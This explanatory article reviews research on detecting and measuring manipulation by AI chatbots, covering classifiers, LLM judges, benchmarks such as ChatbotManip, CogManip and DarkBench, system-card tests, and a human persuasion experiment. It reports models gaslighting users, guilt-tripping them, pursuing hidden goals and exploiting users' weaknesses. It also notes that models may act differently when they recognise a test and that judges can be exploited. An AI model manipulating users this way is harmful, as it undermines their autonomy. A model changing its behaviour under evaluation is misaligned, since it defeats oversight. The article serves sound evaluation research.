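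The large model then wrote explanations for the small one to learn from. Explanations of harmless dialogues tend to contain little beyond "nobody threatens anyone", so the large model also wrote wrong explanations and criticised them to give the small model more to learn from. The small model practised criticising wrong explanations, giving yes-or-no labels with reasons, and giving labels alone. Later rounds dropped the criticism and then the reasons, leaving only the labels.

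The best small model, MiniCPM3-4B, improved from 69.8% to 78.6% accuracy on MentalManip. Most of this gain came from training in general rather than the new method, since an earlier distillation method had already reached 77.2%. The 14% accuracy improvement that Gao and colleagues report is a relative gain for a different small model on courtroom dialogues.

They also tested large models from 2025 without special training. The table shows their results beside the earlier ones. All the tests used MentalManip dialogues on which the labellers agreed, but the samples differed. Some false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

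| Method | Manipulative dialogues flagged | Harmless dialogues flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, plain prompt | 68% | 40% | 66% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, three examples | 79% | 42% | 72% |
| GPT-4, intent-aware prompt | 79% | 41% | 73% |
| GPT-5 Chat, plain prompt | 96% | 80% | 73% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plain prompt | 92% | 64% | 75% |
| MiniCPM3-4B, distilled | 90% | 47% | 79% |

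GPT-5 Chat missed far fewer manipulative dialogues than GPT-4 Turbo, but it also flagged four-fifths of the harmless ones. Its accuracy looks respectable only because most of the test dialogues were manipulative. Stronger models have appeared since and may do better, but they won't necessarily apply the labellers' threshold for what counts as manipulation, and a plain prompt that asks for "elements of mental manipulation" does little to convey it.

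The threshold for flagging manipulation also shifts with the setting. On a set of courtroom exchanges, GPT-5 Chat was right 94% of the time when it flagged something, but it found only 46% of the manipulative exchanges. On much the same task with film dialogue, it flagged far too many exchanges.

### Adding voices

People increasingly talk to chatbots aloud, and tone can turn an innocent sentence into a threat. In *Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech via Synthetic Multi-Speaker Dialogue*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) converted MentalManip dialogues into audio. They gave each character one of six synthetic voices, generated each line separately and joined the lines with short pauses. They then showed four labelled examples to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small model that accepts audio, and played it the clips.

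The model flagged only 87 of 250 manipulative clips, a recall of 34.8%, and correctly cleared 74 of 90 harmless ones (82.2%). In the manipulative clips it caught, almost 80% of the tactics it named were either intimidation or persuasion and seduction. Chen and colleagues suggest that it was responding to sternness or warmth in the speaker's voice. Evasion and rationalization depend more on what the speaker says and may have no distinctive sound.

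These figures don't show that speech itself makes detection harder for models, because the researchers did not run the same model on the transcripts. They also fully tested only that model. They dropped others, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, after those models flagged too many harmless clips in early trials.

Their test on people is a cleaner comparison. Eight students labelled 100 of the conversations, some as text and some as audio. Their majority verdicts matched the original labels for 72% of the transcripts but only 56% of the recordings, and guessing would give about 50%. The recordings may have been poor performances, since a synthetic voice that reads a threat in a pleasant, even tone leaves out a clue that a real speaker would have given.

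The 72% also gives a fairer idea of what to expect from a model reading text, because the new readers disagreed with the original labels on more than a quarter of the dialogues, even though the original labellers had been unanimous on all of them. For a set like this one, where half of the 100 conversations were labelled manipulative, the rates in the table imply that GPT-5 Chat would score about 58% and the distilled MiniCPM3-4B about 72%. Training on the original labels brought a small model roughly level with the new readers, at least at predicting those labels.

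### A list of tactics for AI systems

A chatbot can influence people in ways other than the anger and seduction that matter in films, such as remembering what a user said last month or claiming to have feelings. El-Sayed and colleagues developed a taxonomy of six mechanisms for generative AI, drawing on research in psychology, robotics and other fields, and on workshops with academics. They ranked the mechanisms by the risk of process harm.

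| Mechanism | Examples of what a model might do | Risk of process harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Claim false expertise; pass as a human | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Gaslight; threaten; make empty promises | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | Say "I"; simulate emotion; use a human name | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Flatter; mirror the user; agree too readily | Intermediate |
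| Alteration of the choice environment | Set a default; add a decoy option; cherry-pick facts | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remember details; adapt to the user's views or mood | Lower |

The "manipulative strategies" row comes closest to a list of manipulative cues. Its entries are social conformity pressure, stimulating negative emotions such as guilt and fear, gaslighting, alienation or othering (setting "us" against "them"), scapegoating, threats, and unsubstantiated guarantees or illusions of reward. Several of these are adapted from human tactics. For instance, a chatbot that can't belong to a user's circle of friends can still tell her that her friends would disapprove.

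The features in the other rows can serve honest persuasion as well as manipulation. Personalisation ranks lowest because good advisers also fit their arguments to the listener, for example by mentioning a train's speed to someone in a hurry. But it can make other tactics more effective, as when a chatbot uses a user's known anxiety to frighten them. A classifier that flagged every feature in the table would flag politeness and the word "I". El-Sayed and colleagues offer the list as a starting point, warn that its items overlap, and call the ranking inexact.

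In the subscription app, Reply B told the user that people who quit now usually end up ashamed of themselves. Under this taxonomy, the reply stimulates a negative emotion, and it may also apply conformity pressure, since it appeals to what other people supposedly feel. Two careful labellers could easily agree that it contains a manipulative cue but disagree about which one.

### How an LLM judge works and how people check it

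El-Sayed and colleagues suggested prompting a language model, called an LLM judge, to apply a list of manipulative tactics. The prompt contains the tactics' definitions and examples, known as a codebook, along with the reply to classify and usually some of the preceding conversation. It also specifies a fixed answer format, such as yes or no for each tactic. A script runs this prompt on thousands of replies and counts the answers.

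To validate the judge, people first label a sample of the same replies, using the same codebook and without seeing the judge's answers. Researchers then compare the judge's labels with the people's, and the people's labels with each other. Without the second comparison, researchers cannot tell whether a disagreement comes from a bad judge or a vague codebook.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which studies how models respond when users disagree with them, shows why one agreement score isn't enough to evaluate an automated judge. One expert labelled 320 replies, and a second independently labelled 100 of them. On the hardest label, which had four options, the judge agreed with the first expert about as well as the two experts agreed with each other (kappas of 0.52 and 0.54). But on replies where both experts chose the same option, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the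 time. This rose to 85.2% when the researchers merged the four options into two. The judge could make the broad distinction but could not reliably make the finer one, even when the experts agreed.

Akbulut and colleagues built a judge to detect their eight manipulation cues and collected 5,401 human annotations, mostly from crowd workers, on 499 model replies. The judge had a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 93.8% on one validation set, but on a separate challenge set it matched laypeople's labels only 57.3% of the time. Agreement between experts and laypeople was no better than chance, at −0.046 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between experts and the judge was 0.15.

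When experts and laypeople agree no better than chance, a judge can't match both. Its developers have to choose whose labels to copy, and the cue rates it produces depend partly on that choice, so two companies that use different judges can't directly compare their rates.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) found a moderate correlation, 0.57, between a judge's scores and people's ratings of how manipulative a conversation was. The scores therefore account for about a third of the variation in the ratings. *CogManip* (2026), a test of 15 manipulation strategies, also used a judge alongside human labellers, and acknowledges that assessing covert strategies involves subjective interpretation.

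A judge may also be open to attack. El-Sayed and colleagues caution that people have exploited prompt-only safety classifiers, so these offer little protection against someone who wants to produce manipulative text. They expect classifiers trained on a hundred or more labelled examples to work better.

### When manipulation is rare

About 70% of the dialogues in MentalManip are manipulative, because the researchers searched for manipulative dialogues to include. The share among a chatbot's ordinary replies may be far lower. If so, a classifier with the same error rates would be wrong more often when it flags a chatbot's reply than when it flags a MentalManip dialogue.

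Suppose 1% of 10,000 replies are manipulative, and a classifier has a recall of 90% and flags 5% of harmless replies, which is better than any result in the table above. It catches 90 of the 100 manipulative replies but also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged replies are manipulative, a precision of about 15%.

In general, if *p* is the share of replies that are manipulative, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of harmless replies flagged, then

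precision = *pr* ÷ (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The next table keeps recall at 90% and false alarms at 5%, and changes only how common manipulation is.

| Share of replies that are manipulative | Precision |
|---|---|
| 70% | 98% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Testing this classifier on a dataset like MentalManip would give a precision of 98%, which would badly overstate its precision on ordinary replies. Real results have the same problem. When given three examples, GPT-4 Turbo had a precision of 80% on the film dialogues, but its precision would be under 2% if its error rates stayed the same and only 1% of replies were manipulative.

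Higher recall would hardly help here, because a classifier that caught all 100 manipulative replies would still raise 495 false alarms. For half the flags to be correct, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9%.

Low precision is tolerable when people check the flagged replies. Reading 585 replies to find 90 manipulative ones is much quicker than reading 10,000. A second classifier could also raise precision. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 77% of the replies that both flagged would be manipulative. But two language models may well misclassify the same rude or emotional replies, in which case the second would raise precision much less.

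Showing the flags directly to users is riskier. Smith and colleagues designed an interface that highlights the suspicious words in a chatbot's reply, names the tactic and explains in a sentence how it may be manipulative. If manipulation is rare, many of these warnings could appear on harmless replies. The highlighting at least lets users check the evidence and disagree.

Rarity also distorts estimates of propensity. In the example, the classifier flags 5.85% of replies, nearly six times the true rate. If the researchers know its error rates, they can correct for this:

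true share = (flagged share − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*) = (0.0585 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 1%.

The correction is sensitive to small errors in the estimated false-alarm rate. If researchers wrongly believed that the rate was 5.5%, they would estimate the true share at 0.4%. A small validation sample can easily be wrong by half a percentage point. Comparing two versions of a chatbot with the same judge is safer, provided that the judge makes errors at the same rate on both.

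### From film characters to a polite assistant

The calculation assumed that the classifier's error rates would be the same on the chatbot's replies as on the test, which is doubtful when the test consists of human fiction. Screenwriters make manipulation obvious so that the audience can follow the plot, and their characters shout, sneer and seduce, whereas a commercial assistant is nearly always courteous. If a classifier has learned to associate manipulation with hostility, it may miss Reply B, which is calm and contains no insult, and flag a blunt but honest warning about a scam.

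MentalManip's film labels also have no direct equivalent for some chatbot tactics, such as false urgency or replies that list only the facts in the company's favour.

Using more natural human speech only partly solves the problem. Gao and colleagues built a dataset of 5,000 dialogues from unscripted web videos, with the hesitations and interruptions that scripts leave out. Labellers agreed slightly less than on the film dialogues, with a kappa of 0.52. The dialogues are still between people, and the researchers again used a language model and the MentalManip phrases to find many of the candidates, though they added some dialogues at random. Test sets made from chatbot replies, such as ChatbotManip, are closer to what a company would need to classify.

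Even perfectly accurate labels on chatbot dialogue would not show what the person would have done without the manipulation. The MentalManip labellers judged whether a dialogue had a victim, but they had only the script to go on. If a character gives in after a guilt trip, the script doesn't settle whether she would have given in anyway, and because she is fictional, there may be no fact of the matter. *The Hidden Puppet Master* reports a study that went beyond rating transcripts by recruiting 1,035 people to talk to the models and measuring changes in their beliefs.

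## Testing how often a model manipulates

A classifier needs conversations to label. Users' real chats are often private, and a new model has none, so researchers usually generate conversations themselves. They put the model in situations where manipulation might help it, record what it does, and use the results to estimate how likely it is to manipulate.

### How a test works

Suppose a tester wants to know how often the subscription app's chatbot manipulates people who ask to cancel. She has to choose:

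- a scenario, such as a user who wants to leave after a price rise;
- a goal for the model, which might be to keep the user subscribed, to help her, or nothing in particular;
- a user, either a volunteer or another language model playing a character;
- a number of turns, since a chatbot that politely accepts one refusal may turn to guilt after three;
- a scoring rule, such as an LLM judge with a list of manipulative cues.

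She also has to decide whether to count replies or conversations. If 5% of a chatbot's replies contain a cue, and cues occur independently, about 40% of its ten-reply conversations will contain at least one.

Refusals cause a similar problem. Suppose the tester tells a model to shame users in 100 conversations. It refuses in 80 and uses shame in 15 of the other 20. Its propensity is 15% if she counts refusals as non-manipulative conversations and 75% if she leaves them out. The lower figure is how often the model would shame users if a company gave it this instruction, and the higher one is how often it does so when it doesn't refuse. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted tests from seven academic studies of persuasion and found that five did not mention refusals.

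### Told to manipulate, to persuade or to help

In *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) compared how models behaved when told to use one of seven tactics from Noggle's list, such as guilt-tripping or gaslighting, when told only to be persuasive, and when told only to be helpful. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, all from 2024, in scenarios covering shopping, personal decisions, past referendums and controversial opinions. Seven paid annotators reviewed 553 conversations and rated how far they agreed that the chatbot was manipulative.

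Manipulation appeared in 84% of conversations with an instruction to manipulate, 75% with an instruction to persuade, and 10% with an instruction to help. The small gap between 84% and 75% is the most worrying result, because many companies would see nothing wrong with telling a sales chatbot to be persuasive.

However, the set-up probably inflated the 75% figure. The prompt described a situation in a sentence or two and named an outcome for the model to push, such as a paid "fast pass" through airport security for a family with young children. It gave no price or waiting times, so the model had few good reasons to offer. A chatbot with a full list of a product's real benefits might manipulate less.

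The most common tactic in the persuasive conversations was gaslighting, at 56%, followed by fear (27%) and guilt (26%). The gaslighting figure is uncertain because annotators' agreement on that tactic was only 0.38, where 0 is the level expected by chance, compared with 0.61 on whether a conversation was manipulative at all. Gaslighting may be hard to identify because an honest adviser who disagrees with someone can also make that person doubt their own judgment.

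A bigger limitation is that one model wrote both sides of each conversation. The prompt asked for a realistic dialogue of at least ten turns, including the user's final decision. The 84% shows that models can write a recognisable scene of manipulation on request, but it is weaker evidence of how they would treat a separate person who might object or leave. The prompt apparently named an outcome for the model to push even when it instructed the model to be helpful, so the 10% isn't quite a rate for a chatbot with no persuasive goal.

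Contro and colleagues also used the dataset to test classifiers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether a conversation was manipulative, it had a precision of 87% and a recall of 96%. A much smaller model that they trained on the dataset had a precision of 79% and a recall of 83%. Naming the tactic was harder, and fewer than half of Gemini's labels for fear, emotional blackmail and negging (making people feel bad about themselves) were correct. The researchers consider neither model reliable enough to monitor real chatbots, where manipulation would be rarer and false alarms would be a bigger problem.

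### A test with a hidden goal

*CogManip* tested 13 models as the chatbot, with GPT-4o playing the user. Its 1,000 scenarios are divided equally between emotional support, unclear rules, civic issues, shopping and life planning. Each conversation lasted four turns. Another copy of GPT-4o then scored it from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, for a maximum total of 150.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged above 30, and the other nine models scored significantly lower. The top four are all strong general models, but so is GPT-5.4, which scored lower, so manipulation does not simply increase with ability.

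Three strategies averaged more than 3 points: winning trust through flattery or excessive empathy, seeming to share the user's goals while pursuing others, and posing as neutral while steering. None of the 13,000 conversations contained a flat denial of facts the user had described or a refusal to give up an error the user had pointed out.

Two of the three most common strategies follow almost directly from the instructions. The standard prompt gave every model a "hidden KPI" (a performance target), listed the user's weaknesses, and told the model never to mention the target. A model that obeyed would have a concealed aim regardless of what it said. The prompt also made the model write out a plan for reaching the target, and the judge could read that plan. *CogManip* therefore measures what models do when someone gives them a secret goal and a list of the user's weaknesses. It does not show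 "spontaneous" manipulation, although the paper uses that word for some of DeepSeek-V3.2's behaviour.

The researchers also varied the instructions for two models. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores fell by 1.41 points for encouraging dependence and 1.03 for emotional blackmail. When they gave it extra pressure to get a result, the same scores rose by 0.70 and 0.36. For GPT-5.4, neither change much affected how well the simulated user resisted.

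Oddly, telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective raised its score for posing as neutral. The paper suggests that the model was wording its replies more cautiously. Or the judge may have been unable to tell neutral replies from replies that only posed as neutral.

### Refusing a task and behaving well during it

A model can avoid manipulating people by refusing a persuasion task or by carrying it out honestly. In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured both with a test called PersuSafety. They gave eight models 472 unethical persuasion tasks, such as financial scams, and checked whether the models refused. If a model went ahead, it talked to a simulated target for up to 15 turns, and a judge scored its use of 15 unethical tactics from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present).

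Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often, but it also used unethical tactics heavily in the tasks it accepted. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since each model's score covers only the tasks it accepted. But a similar pattern appeared in 100 ethically neutral tasks, which gave the models much less reason to refuse. In those tasks, Claude scored 1.29 for manipulative emotional appeals, compared with 0.47 for Llama 3.1 8B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also judged the replies, so favouritism towards its own can't explain its high score.

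The models manipulated more when they were told about the target's weaknesses, even in the neutral tasks. Claude's score for emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77 and its score for guilt-tripping from 0.70 to 1.28, while Llama's score for emotional appeals rose from 0.47 to 1.07. Pressure such as a deadline or a penalty had a smaller effect, raising GPT-4o's average across all tactics from 0.24 to 0.29. This suggests that what a company's chatbot knows about its users may matter as much as how hard the company pushes it to sell.

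### Questions written to bring out bad behaviour

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 660 single messages, without giving the models a company's goal to pursue. The messages were written to elicit six "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that work against the user's intentions. Three of the 14 models also labelled all the replies. The idea of using language models as labellers came partly from MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark of behaviour in games.

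On average, 48% of replies showed the pattern that the message was meant to elicit. The rate ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The most common pattern, at 79%, was changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it. Next, at 77%, was trying to build a friendship with the user, often by misrepresenting what a chatbot is. Dishonestly reinforcing the user's views was the rarest, at 13%.

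One of the six patterns, producing harmful content on request, is not manipulation of the user, since someone who asks for a misleading story and gets one has not been tricked. Leaving it out lowers the average only from 48% to 47%, but a model's overall score still combines quite different faults. The researchers also designed the messages to provoke bad behaviour, so the 48% does not measure how often it occurs in ordinary chats.

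### Whether some models are generally more manipulative

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested whether manipulativeness is a stable trait, meaning that a model that manipulates a lot in one test also does so in others. They used six models in 13,590 runs, with tasks that included bargaining, selling a product, arguing for a false claim and sharing a common pool of money. They varied whether the prompt prohibited or permitted manipulation, how much the model stood to gain, and how useful manipulation would be.

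They ranked the models on each of five tasks, using the runs where the prompt permitted manipulation, and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that the models ranked in the same order on two tasks, and −1 means that the order was reversed. The average correlation was 0.055, so a model's rank on one task barely predicted its rank on another. The most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative as a seller.

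Rankings of only six models are noisy, and some of the disagreement may arise because the tasks did not all measure the same thing. The debate score, for instance, measured how far the model shifted the beliefs of simulated jurors, which is closer to efficacy than propensity.

The effect of instructions also depended on the task. In the common-pool game, the most important factor was whether the prompt prohibited or permitted manipulation. For the seller, product quality mattered over three times as much as the prompt's wording. A company that tests its chatbot only on good products could therefore get a misleading result, whatever instructions it gives the chatbot.

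Dementaviciute and colleagues found a similar lack of agreement among nine published tests of persuasion, which they ran on the same 15 models. These tests measure how well a model persuades simulated targets, not how often it tries to. The average rank correlation among the eight reliable tests was 0.25. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion, and in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation.

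Much of that contrast comes from refusals, some of which are easy to miss. One test told models to write paragraphs supporting a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever refused openly, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the claim instead. When it did argue for the claim, it convinced the simulated reader 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models. A low score on a manipulation test may come from a model that could manipulate very well but usually declines to.

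### What developers test

Developers publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's broadest test uses one model to investigate another. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method as it stood in April 2026, Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions per model from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. The investigating model can write the system prompt, play the user, make up tool results, and rewind a conversation to try something else. A separate judge model then scores the tested model on roughly 30 kinds of behaviour. The audit in Anthropic's June 2026 system card has a section devoted to misleading users.

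An investigator that can rewind and try again is good at finding rare failures. For the same reason, its results are better for comparing models than for estimating how often users encounter a failure.

Anthropic also tests whether a model can run an influence campaign for a malicious operator, where the targets are outsiders rather than the model's own user. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that a "helpful-only" version, meant to comply rather than refuse, scored in the range associated with one of the company's risk thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated (too easy to show differences between strong models) and its targets were simulated. The test also measures ability, since ordinary users don't get the helpful-only version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes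 that the card for Mythos 5.2, released in November, covers influence campaigns too.

OpenAI published two automated games with its o1 model in 2024. In MakeMePay, a model plays a con artist who tries to get a donation from another model. In MakeMeSay, it tries to get the other model to say a secret codeword without noticing the trick. The model is told to manipulate in both games, so its success rate doesn't show how often it would manipulate in ordinary use. The games also work badly on models that refuse to play. When Dementaviciute and colleagues ran them, Claude Fable 5.1 refused every MakeMeSay game and nearly every MakeMePay game.

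Google DeepMind's research on manipulation, by Akbulut and colleagues, used human participants instead of simulated ones.

### Simulated users

Simulated users cost little and can't be harmed, but their behaviour depends on their instructions. *CogManip* told its simulated users to waver 30–60% of the time when the chatbot targeted a weakness, so how often they gave way largely reflects the researchers' instructions rather than how real people respond.

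The test setting may also affect how often a chatbot manipulates. *CogManip* prompted the chatbot before each reply to assess whether its last strategy had worked. If guilt-tripping worked on a pliable simulated user, the chatbot might use it again, whereas a real user might have ended the conversation.

In Liu and colleagues' unethical tasks, GPT-4o scored 1.80 for manipulative emotional appeals when told that the target was emotionally sensitive, but 1.12 when told that the target was resilient. A tester could therefore raise or lower a model's score considerably just by changing the mix of targets.

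Rerunning a test with a different language model as the simulated user partially checks whether the results depend on that choice. Dementaviciute and colleagues did this for two tests, and the new rankings of models correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. These correlations are fairly reassuring, but the check can't detect mistakes that both simulated users make about people.

Some tests need hardly any simulation. In the sales task by Zaman and colleagues, a scripted buyer asks five fixed questions about a product, and a program compares each answer with a record of the product's features and defects. This avoids both an unrealistic buyer and an unreliable judge. But it only catches false or misleading answers, so a seller who answered all five questions accurately and then shamed the buyer would get a perfect score.

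### Judges that look too hard

The instructions given to a judge can raise a manipulation score as easily as those given to the chatbot. *CogManip* told its judge that one extra empathetic sentence could count as manipulation, that it should find as many strategies as possible, and that it should not "give 0 lightly". The judge scored 15 strategies, so a few points for each add up. Its totals mostly fell between 20 and 40, while some human annotators used the whole range from 0 to 120. After the researchers adjusted for these differences in scoring, the correlation between the judge and the humans was 0.459, so the judge's scores account for about a fifth of the variation in the human scores.

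The same judge also rated how well the simulated user resisted. The paper reports a correlation of −0.89 between manipulation and resistance, and presents this as evidence that stronger manipulation has more effect. But the judge gave both scores for a conversation in a single answer, so rating the chatbot as very manipulative may well have biased the judge toward rating the user's resistance as low.

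*DarkBench* used three judges, and the one from Google's Gemini family found less bias towards Google's products in Gemini's replies than the GPT and Claude judges did. This difference would not have been visible with a single judge.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. In September changes to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable. It advises reading its alignment results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

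Some manipulation tests are easy to recognise as tests. Few real companies would write "hidden KPI" in a system prompt above a list of the customer's psychological weaknesses. A cautious model might behave unusually well when it sees such a prompt, while another might treat it as role-play and manipulate a character whom it would have treated honestly as a customer. The measured rate of manipulation could therefore be too low or too high. Researchers could check for this by rewriting the prompt as an ordinary business instruction with the same goal and seeing whether the rate changes.

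### From a test to ordinary use

Even an accurate rate applies only to the instructions tested. Estimating how often a chatbot manipulates people in practice also requires knowing how often it receives each kind of instruction. The table applies the rates from *ChatbotManip* to an invented mix of 1,000 conversations.

| Instruction to the chatbot | Rate in *ChatbotManip* | Conversations with this instruction | Manipulative conversations |
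|---|---|---|---|
| Use a manipulative tactic | 84% | 10 | 8 |
| Be persuasive | 75% | 90 | 68 |
| Be helpful | 10% | 900 | 90 |
| All | 17% | 1,000 | 166 |

The overall rate of manipulation is 17%, far below the 84% that headlines would report. More than half of the manipulative conversations come from chatbots instructed to be helpful, because there are so many of these chatbots.

The total therefore depends heavily on the 10%, which is also the easiest figure to get wrong. If annotators had mistaken some harmless conversations for manipulation and the true rate was 2%, the total would fall from 166 to 94. An eight-point error in the 84% would change the total by less than one conversation. Yet at most about a fifth of the annotations in *ChatbotManip* concern helpful conversations, and most of the rest concern conversations in which the researchers had asked for manipulation.

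## Experiments on whether people change their decisions

Tests with simulated users can show how often a chatbot attempts manipulation, but researchers need experiments on people to find out whether the attempts work. They can't observe what a particular user would have done without a shaming message, but they can estimate what a group would have done by randomly assigning who sees the message.

Suppose the subscription app randomly sends each user who asks to cancel either Reply B, the shaming one, or a neutral reply. Some users are determined to leave and others are only briefly annoyed, but if both groups are large, random assignment will give them about the same mix. The share of the neutral group who stay is therefore a good estimate of the share of the Reply B group who would have stayed after a neutral reply.

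The comparison is invalid if the chatbot chooses which users to shame with Reply B. It might use Reply B only on users who have already turned down two offers, and who are more likely to leave regardless of which reply they get. Reply B could then look ineffective even if it persuaded some users to stay.

### Reading an odds ratio

Many experiments report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In the earlier example, 40% of users stay after the neutral reply and 55% stay after Reply B, so

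odds ratio = (0.55 ÷ 0.45) ÷ (0.40 ÷ 0.60) ≈ 1.83.

An odds ratio of 1 means that the two groups did the same, and a figure below 1 means that the message backfired. People often misread 1.83 as "83% more likely to stay". In fact, users are only 38% more likely to stay after Reply B, since 55 is 1.38 times 40. The same odds ratio can describe very different effects, depending on how many people would have stayed anyway:

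| Stay after neutral reply | Stay after Reply B | Difference in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 0.8 | 1.83 |
| 40% | 55% | 15 | 1.83 |
| 90% | 94.3% | 4.3 | 1.83 |

Researchers usually give a 95% confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. With 1,000 users in each group, the interval around 1.83 would run from about 1.5 to 2.2. With 100 in each, it would run from just above 1.0 to 3.2, so the experiment would barely rule out the possibility of no effect.

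### An experiment with 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an experiment of this kind on Gemini 3 Pro. They recruited 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India, and gave each person a task about public policy, investment or health. In the policy task, people considered a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the investment task, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health task, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer known risks.

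About a third of the participants talked to a model prompted to argue for one side and use manipulative cues (explicit steering). Another third talked to a model prompted to argue for one side, but with no instruction to manipulate (non-explicit steering). The rest read flip cards with short written arguments for one side.

Participants rated the options from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the model or reading the cards. Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the side that the model or cards favoured. If a participant already leaned that way, the belief counted as strengthened when it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. These cut-offs lose some information, since a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip but a move from 5 to 45 doesn't.

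Participants could then sign a petition or ask to see a financial or health adviser, and they could commit some of their bonus pay. They could donate it to a campaign group in the policy task, stake it on the strategy they had chosen in the investment task, or give it up for a trial of the supplement in the health task. Participants learned only afterwards that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

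An LLM judge looked for the eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning an out-group were the most common. The non-explicit result shows that giving a model a side to argue for is enough to produce some manipulative cues.

The table gives the main results. The percentages come from the published counts and odds ratios, and each odds ratio compares a model with the flip cards.

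| Outcome | Flip cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering | Odds ratio, non-explicit | Odds ratio, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39 | 1.46 |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 | 2.10 |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Investment: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53 | 4.76 |
| Investment: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 | 3.44 |
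| Investment: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38 | 1.52 |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73 | 1.04 |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 | 1.42 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02 | 1.16 |

The model had its largest effects on investment, where people were about three times as likely to strengthen their belief (49% against 17%, an odds ratio of 4.76). In the health task, the model did little better than the cards, and under non-explicit steering it strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

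Effects on people's actions were smaller than effects on their beliefs. The model clearly increased the share who staked their bonus and raised petition signing from 34% to about 40%. The intervals for donations and supplement trials include 1, so those differences could be due to chance. The models also had no clear effect on requests to see an adviser.

Some of the rise in petition signing follows directly from the change in belief. Participants always saw a petition that matched their final view, so only people who ended up on the model's side could sign a petition for that side. The investment measure has a different weakness, because it counts anyone who staked the bonus on their own strategy, which could include people who had confidently ignored the model's advice.

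Results also differed by country, especially between India and the other two. Indian participants were more likely to commit to action on policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one country may not apply in another, which seems right. But the experiment can't show that Indians respond differently to the same messages, because the Indian participants saw different policies and funds from the others. People in India may change their minds about farm subsidies more easily than people in Britain do about high-speed rail.

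### More manipulation without more effect

Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned people to the two kinds of steering, so comparing them gives the best evidence on whether the cues worked. In the policy task, explicit steering more than tripled the share of replies with a cue but made no significant difference to any outcome. How often a model used the cues was therefore a poor guide to how much it influenced people.

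The cues may still have had an effect. Beliefs flipped for 49% of people under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering. With around 500 people in each group, the data fit a rate under explicit steering anywhere from about 3 points lower to about 9 points higher than under non-explicit steering. Some cues may also have helped the model change beliefs while others hindered it, leaving little overall difference.

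Explicit steering did do better on two other measures, strengthening more beliefs about investment and flipping more beliefs about health. Nobody counted the manipulative cues in those conversations, so it is unclear whether the cues caused these results. Participants also rated the explicitly steered health model as more knowledgeable (3.32 out of 5, against 2.78) and more helpful (3.16 against 2.71), so the instruction to manipulate may instead have changed people's minds about health by making the conversation livelier.

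Akbulut and colleagues also checked which cues were correlated with changes in belief and behaviour. They corrected this analysis after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. In the corrected version, people were less likely to move towards the model's side if their conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to if the model had maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information.

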